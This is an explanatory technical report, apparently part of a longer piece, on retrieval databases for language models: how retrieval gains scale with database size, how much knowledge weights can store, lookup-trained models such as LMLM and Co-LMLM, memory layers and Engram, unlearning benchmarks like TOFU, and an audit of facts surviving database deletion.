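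1 billion tokens in the database: gain = 0.01321 × ln(1,000,001) = 0.183

20 billion tokens in the database: gain = 0.01321 × ln(20,000,001) = 0.222

The loss here is the perplexity per character of the correct answer, not bits. If it were 2.00 without retrieval, the smaller database would reduce it to 1.82 and the larger one to 1.78. These figures assume a natural logarithm, since Singh and colleagues don't state the base. With base 10, the reductions would be 0.079 and 0.096 instead of 0.18 and 0.22. In either case, the smaller database provides 82 percent of the gain from a database 20 times its size.

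A model with 3 billion weights and the same ratio of training tokens to weights would gain about half as much, because 3^−0.604 = 0.515. Training the 1-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion would reduce its gain to 55 percent.

To test the law, Singh and colleagues left out the results for some combinations of model size and training, then predicted them from the rest. The average error was 6.3 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for a simpler law in which the gain doesn't depend on the model. The law failed to predict the 30-million-weight model's results from those of the larger models, with an average error of 33 percent. Larger models gained more, rather than less, from retrieval on two of the nine tests.

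Across all the tests, the median database with one token per weight gave 91 percent of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed. By the formula, even a database of a million tokens, smaller than any they describe, would lower perplexity on Natural Questions by 0.091, half as much as a billion tokens would. A random million tokens from the web would rarely contain the answer to a given question, so some of the gain probably comes from passages that only indicate the topic or the kind of answer to expect. The researchers read some of the retrieved passages and found that many matched the topic of the question but didn't contain the answer. Retrieval hardly changed the proportion of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions.

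Like Fang and colleagues, they found that most of the benefit doesn't require unseen text. For models with 728 million weights or more, databases made from the training text gave 72 to 92 percent of the gain that databases of unseen text gave. The advantage of unseen text was largest for models with little training and nearly disappeared for those with the most training.

Retrieval improved perplexity more for small models than for large ones, but on all six multiple-choice tests it improved accuracy more for larger models and for those with more training per weight. These results can differ because perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the other options. Suppose retrieval raises a small model's probability for the correct option from 0.02 to 0.06 and for a wrong one from 0.05 to 0.10. The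 correct option is three times as likely as before, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model might go from 0.20 to 0.25 for the correct option and from 0.22 to 0.18 for the wrong one. Its probability for the correct option rises by only a quarter, but it now answers correctly.

Singh and colleagues also estimated how many training tokens each database token replaces. For Natural Questions, the figure was 0.23 at one training token per weight, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred. The figure rises because additional training helps a model less the more it has already trained, so it can be high even when the absolute gain from retrieval is small. These estimates are rough. For CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average was 678, mainly because extra training helped so little on that test.

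### Whether the benefit levels off

Shao and colleagues saw no obvious saturation as their database grew to 1.4 trillion tokens, while Singh and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from the first few billion. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Shao and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing ones, mainly with 7 to 13 billion weights | Their own, with 30 million to 3 billion weights |
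| Largest database | 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Source of the text | Eight domains, including Wikipedia | One web crawl |
| Retriever | 177 million weights, exact search | 8 billion weights, compressed index |
| Passages in the prompt | Three, of up to 256 words | Five, of 900 tokens |
| Main measure | Accuracy and perplexity of running text | Perplexity of the correct answer |

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe a logarithmic curve. Shao and colleagues plotted scores against the logarithm of database size, so a curve that gains the same amount from every tenfold increase appears as a straight line, with no sign of leveling off. The law that Singh and colleagues fitted has no upper limit either. If it held far beyond their data, a database the size of MassiveDS would reduce perplexity on Natural Questions by 0.279, compared with 0.222 for 20 billion tokens.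 That is a quarter more benefit from 72 times as much text, which could be described as either continued improvement or saturation.

The measures also differ, and a small model's perplexity can level off when its exact answers have barely begun to improve. Llama 2 7B is much better than a small model at finding an answer in a passage, so it benefits whenever a larger database adds a page with the right answer. In text prediction, a larger database is also more likely to contain a near-copy of the test text.

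The benefit of a larger database should also level off sooner for common knowledge than for obscure facts. If a fact appears in m separate documents, a random fraction p of the database contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. A random 1 percent of the database therefore has about a 99 percent chance of containing a fact that appears in 500 documents, but only a 1 percent chance if the fact appears in a single document.

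A small database can work well if its operator knows which documents matter. Fang and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on SimpleQA to 69.0 percent with a carefully extracted copy of Wikipedia, which has 22 billion tokens, and to 73.7 percent with all their sources. Adding only SimpleQA's non-Wikipedia reference pages to the Wikipedia copy raised the score from 69.0 to 85.2 percent. Only a small fraction of those pages were in Common Crawl, so a larger crawl would not necessarily have included them.

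### How much the weights can store

A database would matter much less if a model's weights could hold everything in the training text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates how much weights can hold by using synthetic facts that link a subject, an attribute and a value, in the way that a real fact links the United States, its capital and Washington, D.C. Models stored 2 bits of such knowledge per weight, even when each weight took up only 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

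Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and so can be predicted only if memorised. They measured how many bits each trained model would save in compressing its training strings. As they added more strings, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The two capacity estimates measure different abilities, recalling facts in answer to questions and reproducing strings.

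Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the size of its training text. Ordinary text can't be compressed nearly that much.

In practice, models fall far short of these limits. By either estimate, Llama 3.1 8B could store Wikipedia, which contains over 70 percent of the answers to SimpleQA. Without retrieval, though, it got almost all of the questions wrong. The estimates assume that training repeats each fact many times, but obscure facts may appear only once or twice in real training data. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

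Li measured recall in existing models with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the proportion of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, recall improved by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li would have expected 1.29 points a month if recall had improved as fast as performance on ordinary benchmarks. Better training seems to make small models better at reasoning without giving them more room for obscure facts, so they should still benefit from a database.

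A mixture-of-experts model can add weights without a proportional increase in computation, because each token passes through only some of them. Li found that the total number of weights predicted these models' recall better than the number active for each token. The models can therefore store more facts with only moderate computation per token, but the facts are still in the weights.

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model of fixed size can recall any number of facts if it can query a database. It also proves that the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts if the model relies on memory alone. The paper later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

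A counting argument shows why memory has a limit. Suppose a model has to know the birthplaces of F people, each of whom could come from any of 128 towns. There are 128^F possible lists of birthplaces, and each needs different weights, because the same weights always give the same answers. P weights of b bits each have 2^(bP) possible settings. Since 128 is 2⁷, the model needs

bP ≥ 7F

For a million people, that means at least 437,500 weights if each one stores a full 16 bits. At the practical rate of 2 bits per weight, it means 3.5 million.

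A model with a database only has to copy. When asked where Kim Perial was born, it copies the name and the attribute "birthplace" into a query, then copies the result into its answer. Odonnat (2026) explained in a talk on the paper that the size of this model doesn't depend on how many people the database covers.

Houliston and colleagues checked this by training small models on invented facts and finding the smallest one that could recall 95 percent of them. Without a database, the required size grew in proportion to the number of facts, though correlated facts required fewer weights. With a database, the required size stopped growing once the number of facts passed a certain point.

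The proof assumes that the database returns the right entry for every query. Houliston and colleagues used structured queries with exact matches, which avoid the errors of embedding search over web text. The proof also covers only recall. A model still needs enough weights to understand the question and reason with what it finds, which is where retrieval helped the weaker models least.

Access to a database also didn't stop the models from memorising. When there were few facts to learn, models with a database memorised them and did badly when the researchers gave them a new database. They didn't learn to write queries that worked on new databases until there were many more facts. Developers who add retrieval to a finished model don't create even this pressure to query instead of memorise, because the model did its memorising before it got a database.

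## Training a model to look facts up instead of memorising them

Adding a database to an ordinary model does not remove the facts already memorised in its weights. RETRO trained with a database but could still memorise its training text, because its loss covered every token. To keep a fact out of the weights, developers have to change which tokens the network trains on.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained a model to look facts up instead of memorising them. They marked the facts in the training text, copied them into a database and left the looked-up values out of the loss. They first called the result a large memory language model and later a limited memory language model (LMLM).

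### Marking facts and leaving them out of the loss

LMLM stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "Birth_Date" and "August 15, 1769". To find such facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate a small set of passages, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these examples and used it to annotate the rest. This produced 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities.

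GPT-4o could see each whole passage while annotating it, so some of its lookups depended on words that came later. A language model writes from left to right and can only request a fact that the preceding text leads up to. To find the unsuitable lookups, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained another copy of Llama on the annotations and measured how well it predicted each lookup from the text before it. They discarded lookups whose entity or relation was among the 10 percent it predicted worst.

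The annotated training text contains each lookup just before the fact itself. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes:

| Part of the sequence | Does the model train on it? |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes |
| Marker that opens a lookup | Yes |
| "Napoleon" (the entity) | Yes |
| Marker that separates entity from relation | Yes |
| "Birth_Date" (the relation) | Yes |
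| Marker that requests the value | Yes |
| "August 15, 1769" (the returned value) | No |
| Marker that closes the lookup | No |
| "August 15, 1769" (the original text) | Yes |

The loss is the usual one with two kinds of token left out:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), over every t except returned values and closing markers

The model does train on the date in the original text, but the same date appears a few tokens earlier, so the network can copy it. Without the lookup, the network might give the date a probability of 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits, and training would shift the weights to make that date more likely after Napoleon's name. With the returned value in its context, the network might give the date a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.07 bits, so memorising the date would barely reduce the loss further.

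The network still learns from the lookup that people have birth dates and that one should follow "was born on". It also trains as usual on any fact the annotator missed.

To look up a fact while writing, LMLM generates the opening marker, the entity and the relation. A program then compares an embedding of this query with embeddings of the stored facts and inserts the value of the closest match, so a query for "Date of Birth" can find "Birth_Date". If nothing is similar enough, the program inserts the word "unknown". Zhao and colleagues also tried restricting the model to queries that exist in the database, but this made its biographies less accurate.

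### What LMLM gained and what it still remembered

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 382 million weights, each with a standard twin that trained on the same text without lookups. They used two tests of factual accuracy. In FactScore, a model writes short biographies, and the score is the percentage of its statements that a reference source supports. In T-REx, it completes factual sentences. The results for the largest model were:

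| Model | FactScore (percent) | T-REx (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard twin | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM with the database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 |

LMLM came close to Llama 2 7B, which has 18 times as many weights. The comparison favours LMLM somewhat, because it was trained only on Wikipedia and the tests cover the kind of facts found in Wikipedia.

With the database off, LMLM still completed 38.5 percent of the T-REx sentences correctly. Some of these answers were probably guesses. One sentence describes Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, as an Indian "actor", which a model could guess without knowing anything about him. But guessing is unlikely to explain all the correct answers, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

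On biographies of invented authors, the loss on values returned by the database fell quickly during ordinary training but stayed high during LMLM's. This is weaker evidence than the test with the database off, because LMLM never trains on the tokens at those positions. Its loss there could stay high even if the network had picked up the facts elsewhere.

Lookups can also return the wrong value. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, LMLM queried the database for the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model wrote "2013" instead. A developer who reads the full output can at least see that the year didn't come from the database.

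### Searching with the model's internal state

LMLM stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, a format that many facts don't fit neatly, and it has to write out every query in words. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its database can hold any short piece of text, and the language model itself produces the query as an embedding.

After "Napoleon was born on", Co-LMLM generates a single marker that starts a lookup. A program uses the network's final list of numbers at that position, called the hidden state, to search the database. It finds the closest entry and, if that entry is similar enough, inserts its text after the marker. The model then continues the sentence with or without that text.

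Unlike kNN-LM, which searches at every token, Co-LMLM searches only where it generates a marker, and the retrieved text becomes part of its context.

To make the hidden state a good query, Feldman and colleagues paired each marked fact with a question it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The same network turns the question into an embedding. Training moves the hidden state at the fact towards the embedding of its question and away from the embeddings of other questions. This contrastive training runs alongside ordinary next-token prediction.

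The loss for next-token prediction is

L_NTP = −Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), over every t outside M

where M contains the positions of the inserted facts and the closing markers. The opening marker stays in the loss because the model has to learn when to search.

For the contrastive loss, let fᵢ be the hidden state at fact i and qᵢ the embedding of its question, both scaled to length 1. With B facts in a training batch,

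ℓᵢ(f→q) = log [ exp(fᵢ · qᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ (k = 1 to B) exp(fᵢ · qₖ ÷ τ) ]

L_CL = −(1 ÷ 2B) × Σ (i = 1 to B) [ ℓᵢ(f→q) + ℓᵢ(q→f) ]

The term ℓᵢ(q→f) is the same with facts and questions exchanged, so each question also has to pick out its own fact. The model trains on the sum

L = L_NTP + 0.25 × L_CL

Dividing by the constant τ, set to 0.07, magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose a batch has only two facts, and the Napoleon fact has an inner product of 0.90 with its own question and 0.62 with the other. The difference of 0.28, divided by 0.07, is 4, so its own question gets e⁴ = 54.6 times the weight of the other. That is a share of 0.982, for a loss of −ln(0.982) = 0.018. If the two inner products were equal, the share would be 0.5 and the loss 0.693.

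The questions are needed only for training. To build the database, Feldman and colleagues ran the trained model over the annotated text and saved the hidden state at each marker, together with the original wording of the fact. Two documents that introduce Napoleon's birth date in different words should produce similar hidden states, because training matched both to nearly the same question.

The database built from Wikipedia had about 240 million entries, and adding web text from FineWeb-Edu brought it to 2.2 billion. For comparison, rebuilding the original LMLM on the same Wikipedia text gave about 145 million entries.

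### How well Co-LMLM recalls facts

The best-performing Co-LMLM has 360 million weights and trained on 90 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with some Wikipedia added at the end. Feldman and colleagues tested it with the Wikipedia database. They also tested its standard twin with ordinary retrieval in context, which put four Wikipedia passages in the prompt. All scores are percentages:

| Test | Standard twin | Twin with passages in the prompt | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with retrieval off |
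|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 18.9 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 86.4 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | – | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Much of Co-LMLM's advantage over its twin comes from having Wikipedia available during the test. When the twin also had Wikipedia, Co-LMLM was better on SimpleQA Verified and PopQA and worse on TriviaQA and T-REx. The two methods also work together, and Co-LMLM scored 27.8 percent on SimpleQA Verified when its prompt included passages as well.

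Co-LMLM scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA Verified, about level with GPT-4o mini's score on the public leaderboard and higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model. But the test is meant to measure knowledge in the weights, so the larger models presumably answered from memory while Co-LMLM could look things up. The test also measures recall of isolated facts, not general ability. On five multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science, where random guessing gives 30.7 percent, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 percent, almost the same as its twin's 55.0. Moving facts out of the weights therefore did not make it worse at these tests, though it is still a very small model.

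To find out how much Co-LMLM had memorised, Feldman and colleagues prevented it from generating the lookup markers. Its scores dropped sharply, which they take as evidence that its knowledge had moved to the database. However, the drop shows only that the model depends on retrieval. Comparing its scores with those of the standard twin better shows what the training kept out of the weights.

By that comparison, the training kept a substantial share of well-known facts out of the model's weights. With retrieval off, Co-LMLM scored half as high as its twin on TriviaQA and a third lower on T-REx. The two were nearly equal on PopQA, perhaps because the twin had memorised few facts about the obscure subjects in that test. On FactScore, Co-LMLM did better than its twin even without retrieval, but FactScore measures the share of statements that are correct, so a model can also raise its score by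 making safer statements.

These scores may understate what the weights contain. Co-LMLM was trained to generate a marker before stating a fact, so blocking the marker puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it may fail to state a fact it has learned.

Feldman and colleagues tested the database of 2.2 billion entries only on text prediction. Co-LMLM predicted web text much better with this database than with the Wikipedia database, but predicted Simple English Wikipedia slightly worse. With it, Co-LMLM also predicted web text better than SmolLM2-360M, a model of the same size trained on more than 40 times as much text. Some of this gain may come from test overlap, since web pages often repeat one another.

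These measurements included a lookup wherever the annotators had marked a fact, regardless of how likely the model was to search there by itself. Feldman and colleagues repeated the calculation in a deliberately pessimistic way, adding the full loss on every opening marker, and the models ranked in the same order.

Using the hidden state as the query accounts for much of the improvement over the original LMLM. Feldman and colleagues trained another version on the same annotated text but had it write its queries as questions. It scored only 7.5 percent on SimpleQA Verified and took 28.6 milliseconds to form a query, compared with 2.2 milliseconds for Co-LMLM. A hidden state can reflect everything the model has read so far, most of which a short question leaves out.

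### Missed lookups, annotation costs and small scale

Feldman and colleagues examined Co-LMLM's answers to 100 PopQA questions. Of the 45 wrong answers, 32 followed a search that failed to return the expected fact, and 12 occurred because the model did not search for it. In the remaining case, the model retrieved the right fact but did not state it.

Some searches failed because the questions were ambiguous. At least five books are titled *Rage*, and when asked for the author, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, while the test's answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Other failures were plain mistakes. When the question was who directed *The Photo*, the search returned a cinematographer, and the model then described a photographic magazine.

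When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director but never its screenwriter. Forcing it to search before answering fixed this and raised its score on SimpleQA Verified from 21.7 to 27.6 percent. On PopQA, forced searches corrected 101 answers but also made 63 correct answers wrong.

The quality of the annotations limits both models. For Co-LMLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents, and Feldman and colleagues used these to train two smaller models, one to mark facts and one to write the questions. They then had Claude Opus 5 check 790 of the smaller models' annotations. The smaller models had missed 19 of 723 facts, but only 76 percent of their annotations were correct in every respect. In many of the errors, they had marked something that wasn't a fact worth looking up. A few questions revealed information from later in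 the document, which can put that information into the weights.

Annotation can take as much computation as training. At about 2 operations per weight to read a token and 6 to train on one, the original LMLM's costs come to roughly:

annotating one token with an 8B model: 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations

training the 382M model on one token, eight times: 8 × 6 × 382 million = 18 billion operations

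The annotator also had to write out the annotated text, so the actual compute was higher. Co-LMLM's annotators are much smaller and don't rewrite the documents. The compute needed for annotation also depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a larger model.

Nobody has shown that the method works at the size of current commercial models. Co-LMLM has 360 million weights, and Feldman and colleagues left further training, such as teaching it to follow instructions, to future work. Such training would change the model's hidden states, which serve as the database keys, so developers might have to recompute billions of keys after each round of fine-tuning.

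### Memory banks that nobody can read

Other researchers also store knowledge separately, but in trained weights, as in Engram. They add a large bank of extra weights, which contains no readable text, and the model uses only a small part of it at a time.

One such design is the memory layer. At each token, the network produces a query, compares it with a set of keys, and adds up the values stored under the closest ones, giving closer matches more influence. Training sets both the keys and the values. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a version that scales to very large numbers of keys and values, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) enlarged it to 128 billion weights.

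Comparing the query with each of so many keys would be slow, so memory layers split the query in half and compare each half with its own list of half-keys. Any half-key from the first list can pair with any from the second to form a full key, so with 1,024 half-keys in each list, 2,048 comparisons cover 1,048,576 full keys. A full key's score is the sum of its two halves' scores, so the network can find exactly the best full keys by combining only the top half-keys from each list.

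A model with 1.3 billion ordinary weights and the largest bank came close to Llama 2 7B on factual questions, although Llama 2 used ten times as much computation in training. Berges and colleagues also compared models with 373 million ordinary weights. On TriviaQA, the plain model scored 17.7, a mixture-of-experts model 19.9 and a model with memory layers 28.1, although the mixture-of-experts model had more weights in total. Memory layers offer little control, though, because an operator who wanted to remove a fact would first have to find which of the million or more values contribute to it, and those values may contribute to other facts too.

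*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* compares Engram, which uses the last two or three tokens to look up rows in a table, with a mixture-of-experts model that has the same total number of weights and the same computation per token. Engram raised scores on TriviaQA from 48.8 to 50.7 percent, on MMLU from 57.4 to 60.4 and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9. Reasoning gained more than factual recall, although a memory might be expected to help most with facts. According to the paper, an ordinary network uses several early layers to piece together a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", while a table can supply the result at once and leave more layers for the rest of the problem.

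When DeepSeek's researchers switched the table off, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. This suggests that the table holds much of the factual knowledge. But some of the drop may come from disrupting the network, which had never trained without the table.

An operator can't remove one fact from Engram by clearing a row of its table. There are far more possible phrases than rows, so unrelated phrases share rows. Engram looks up several rows for each phrase to reduce the resulting confusion, but clearing a row would still affect every phrase that uses it.

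Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, organised a memory bank by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into 16 smaller ones. Each cluster has its own block of weights, trained only on documents from that cluster. For each question, the system finds the matching cluster at each level and adds its block to a small main network, which handles language and common knowledge.

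The system fetches 18 million weights, chosen by topic, from a bank of 4.6 billion and adds them to a main network of 160 million. This model averaged 40.3 percent on seven tests that require specific knowledge, compared with 40.9 percent for an ordinary model with 410 million weights. Adding the same block of 18 million weights for every topic gave only 35.7 percent, so choosing the blocks by topic accounts for most of the gain. The benefit was greatest for rare facts. A network with 1.4 billion weights gave the correct atomic number for 17 percent of the least-mentioned chemical elements without the fetched weights and 83 percent with them.

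Pouransari and colleagues also compared the memories with retrieved text. The 1.4-billion-weight model averaged 46.9 percent alone, 49.2 with Wikipedia passages in its prompt and 52.4 with the memories. They used a simple retriever and models without instruction tuning, so a better retrieval system might have narrowed or reversed the difference.

This design gives operators more control than memory layers or Engram, because they know which documents trained each block and can withhold it. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, a model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70 to 20 percent, a result they call preliminary. The control is coarse, because this model has only 4,096 clusters at its finest level. Each of those blocks covers about 780,000 documents on average, and withholding one affects everything the model learned from them. The main network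 also trains on all the documents, so it may still know some of the facts in a block that an operator has removed.

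## Removing knowledge by deleting database entries

An operator may have to remove a fact from a language model because it is private, false or unlawful to keep. If the fact is in the model's database, the operator can delete the entry. The model may still give the fact afterwards if its weights have retained it or if other entries reveal it.

### Measuring whether a model has forgotten

Removing a fact from a model's weights is hard because no weights are specific to it. Each training document changes weights that many other documents also change, so an adjustment that suppresses one fact tends to damage others. Retraining the model without the documents that contain the fact is sure to work, but it costs too much to repeat for every removal request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model, with the aim of making it behave as if it had never been trained on those documents.

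*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests such methods using 200 fictional authors. GPT-4 invented the authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this set. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, then use an unlearning method to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy on only the remaining authors.

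The main score, forget quality, measures how closely the two models agree on questions about the removed authors. For each question, the researchers compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer

The truth ratio divides the average probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded version of the right answer, with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. The right answer is reworded because the model may have memorized the original phrasing. For example, one question asks what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. A model trained on the answer might give historical fiction a probability of 0.8 and the wrong genres an average of 0.2, for a truth ratio of 0.25. A model that had never seen the answer might find all the genres about equally likely, for a ratio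 near 1. If unlearning lowered the probability of the right answer to 0.01 and left the wrong ones at 0.2, the ratio would be 20, which would also reveal that the model once knew the answer.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting, but it means only that the test found no difference. A model fails if the gap exceeds about 14 percentage points when the test covers ten authors and 200 questions, or about 30 points when it covers two authors and 40 questions.

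TOFU also scores what the model can still do. It applies three measures of answer quality to three sets of questions (about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general), which gives nine scores between 0 and 1. Maini and colleagues combine them with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.31 but an ordinary average of 0.81.

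None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked well. When they tried to remove two invented authors, no method reached a p-value of 0.05. When they tried to remove more, the models that forgot the authors were no longer usable. For example, one answer about an author's future plans ended in "running running running". One method did the most damage to closely related facts. The model lost most on the other invented authors, less on real authors and little on general knowledge.

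Forget quality can mislead. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose p-value rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵ after unlearning, although it still gave the answers it was supposed to forget in full. On reworded versions of those answers, it had come to resemble a model never trained on them, but it still assigned the original wording a high probability. Both p-values are far below 0.05, so the model still failed the test, but a researcher who only compared scores might have taken the increase for progress.

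### Deleting entries from lookup-trained models

LMLM and Co-LMLM, the models trained to look up marked facts instead of memorising them, both pass the TOFU unlearning benchmark when researchers delete the relevant database entries. The models need no further training.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in all 4,000 TOFU answers and built a database from them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to look up facts, first on annotated Wikipedia text and then on the annotated answers. After they deleted the entries for ten authors, the model's p-value was above 0.05 and its utility hadn't dropped. Feldman and colleagues got the same result with the 360-million-weight Co-LMLM, after adding the TOFU biographies to its Wikipedia database and fine-tuning it on the annotated answers.

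Both groups compared deletion with negative preference optimization (NPO), a leading method for removing knowledge from a model's weights. NPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability than it originally did. The training updates shrink as that probability falls, which makes NPO less destructive than earlier methods, but it still lowered utility in both comparisons.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) measured the trade-off on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, by how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. NPO lowered the overlap by 22.9 percentage points for the authors to be removed and by 15.8 points for those to be kept. Gradient difference, a method that also trains on the authors to be kept, lowered their overlap by only 1.5 points, but it lowered the overlap for the authors to be removed by only 6.3 points.

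TOFU is an easy test for deletion. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database held every fact in the set, and no other document mentioned the invented authors. These facts also appeared only in the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning left the looked-up values out of the loss, so the result doesn't show what would happen to facts a model had already memorised. The forget-quality scores of LMLM and NPO aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues computed LMLM's probabilities on text that included lookups.

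### An audit of what survives deletion

If a model still gives an answer after the fact is deleted from its database, the answer may come from its weights or from another entry. A single score can't distinguish these causes. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) separated them by testing the released 382-million-parameter LMLM in three conditions: with the database intact, with the fact deleted and retrieval on, and with the fact deleted and retrieval off.

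To delete a fact f, such as "Geri Halliwell", "Famous For", "Spice Girls", the researchers removed every entry that matched its entity, relation and value, including under alternative names, and then checked that none was left. They defined two quantities for each fact:

L(f) = 1 if the model answers correctly with f deleted and retrieval off, otherwise 0

R(f) = 1 if the model answers correctly with f deleted and retrieval on, but not with retrieval off, otherwise 0

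The average of L over all facts is the residual recall, the share of deleted facts that the model still recalls from its weights. The average of R is the share of facts that retrieval restores.

Raeesi and Roed used the database released with LMLM and 12 small ones that they built about countries, politicians and sports. They ran 12,228 deletion tests, asking about each of 2,038 facts in six ways. These included a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a sentence to continue.

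The model gave the deleted answer from its weights in 14 of them, a residual recall of 0.11 percent. That may be too low, because Raeesi and Roed required an exact match. LMLM had still completed over a third of the T-REx sentences with its database off in a test that accepted an answer if the right word was among the first five. When the model continued sentences about countries with retrieval off, using the simplest database, it never matched exactly, but its outputs contained on average 18 percent of the tokens in the correct answers. Some of these may have been common words, but some outputs probably included the right name among other text.

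With retrieval off, the program returned the word "unknown" as the looked-up value, which may also have made the model less likely to state facts it had memorised. Without an ordinary model of the same size for comparison, we can't tell how many of these facts such a small model would have memorised anyway.

Far more answers survived through retrieval. The table shows the results for each kind of database:

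| Database | Correct before deletion (percent) | Correct after deletion, retrieval on (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Released with LMLM | about 46 | 0.7 |
| One entry per fact | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Extra entries with the same entity but another answer | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Extra entries with the same answer | about 33 | 13.6 |

These percentages understate how often deletion failed, because they include facts that the model couldn't state even with the database intact. In the databases with extra entries for the same answer, the model gave about two-fifths as many correct answers after deletion as before. The 13.6 percent is also an average of very different results. For countries, the model still gave between 23 and 46 percent of the deleted answers, depending on the prompt. For politicians, few answers could remain after deletion because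 the model gave almost none before it.

The 0.7 percent figure for the released database comes from four answers out of 600. Raeesi and Roed tested 100 of the database's 54.6 million facts, too few to establish a precise rate.

One of their examples shows how an answer survives. They deleted the entry

United States → Capital → Washington, D.C.

but the database also contained

Government of United States → Seat of Government → Washington, D.C.

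The deletion procedure did not remove this entry because its entity and relation weren't listed as other names for "United States" and "Capital". When the researchers asked for the capital, the program returned this entry instead of the deleted one, and the model copied "Washington, D.C." into its answer. In another database, the closest remaining entry gave New York City as the largest city in the United States, and the model named New York City as the capital.

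The fault lies in the database. The model sent a query and copied the value that came back, as it was trained to do. Training it further to forget the capital would achieve little, since it didn't give the answer with retrieval off. The wording of the question mattered much less than the contents of the database. Averaged over the kinds of database, the share of surviving answers ranged only from 6.1 percent with fill-in-the-blank sentences to 9.9 percent with direct questions.

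The search settings probably made the problem worse. LMLM's original program rejects poor matches, but Raeesi and Roed's version returned the closest entry even when nothing was similar enough. A stricter setting should block some of the answers that survived deletion, but also cause more failed lookups for facts the operator wants to keep. It wouldn't block a close paraphrase.

Raeesi and Roed suggest two remedies but have not yet tested them. An operator could delete every entry whose embedding lies within a certain distance of the deleted one, but a distance large enough to include entries about the seat of government might also include entries about the largest city. Alternatively, the database could store each fact once, with all other versions pointing to that record, so that one deletion removes them all. Both remedies require someone to decide whether an entry about the seat of government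 states the same fact as one about the capital.

### Finding every copy in a trillion tokens

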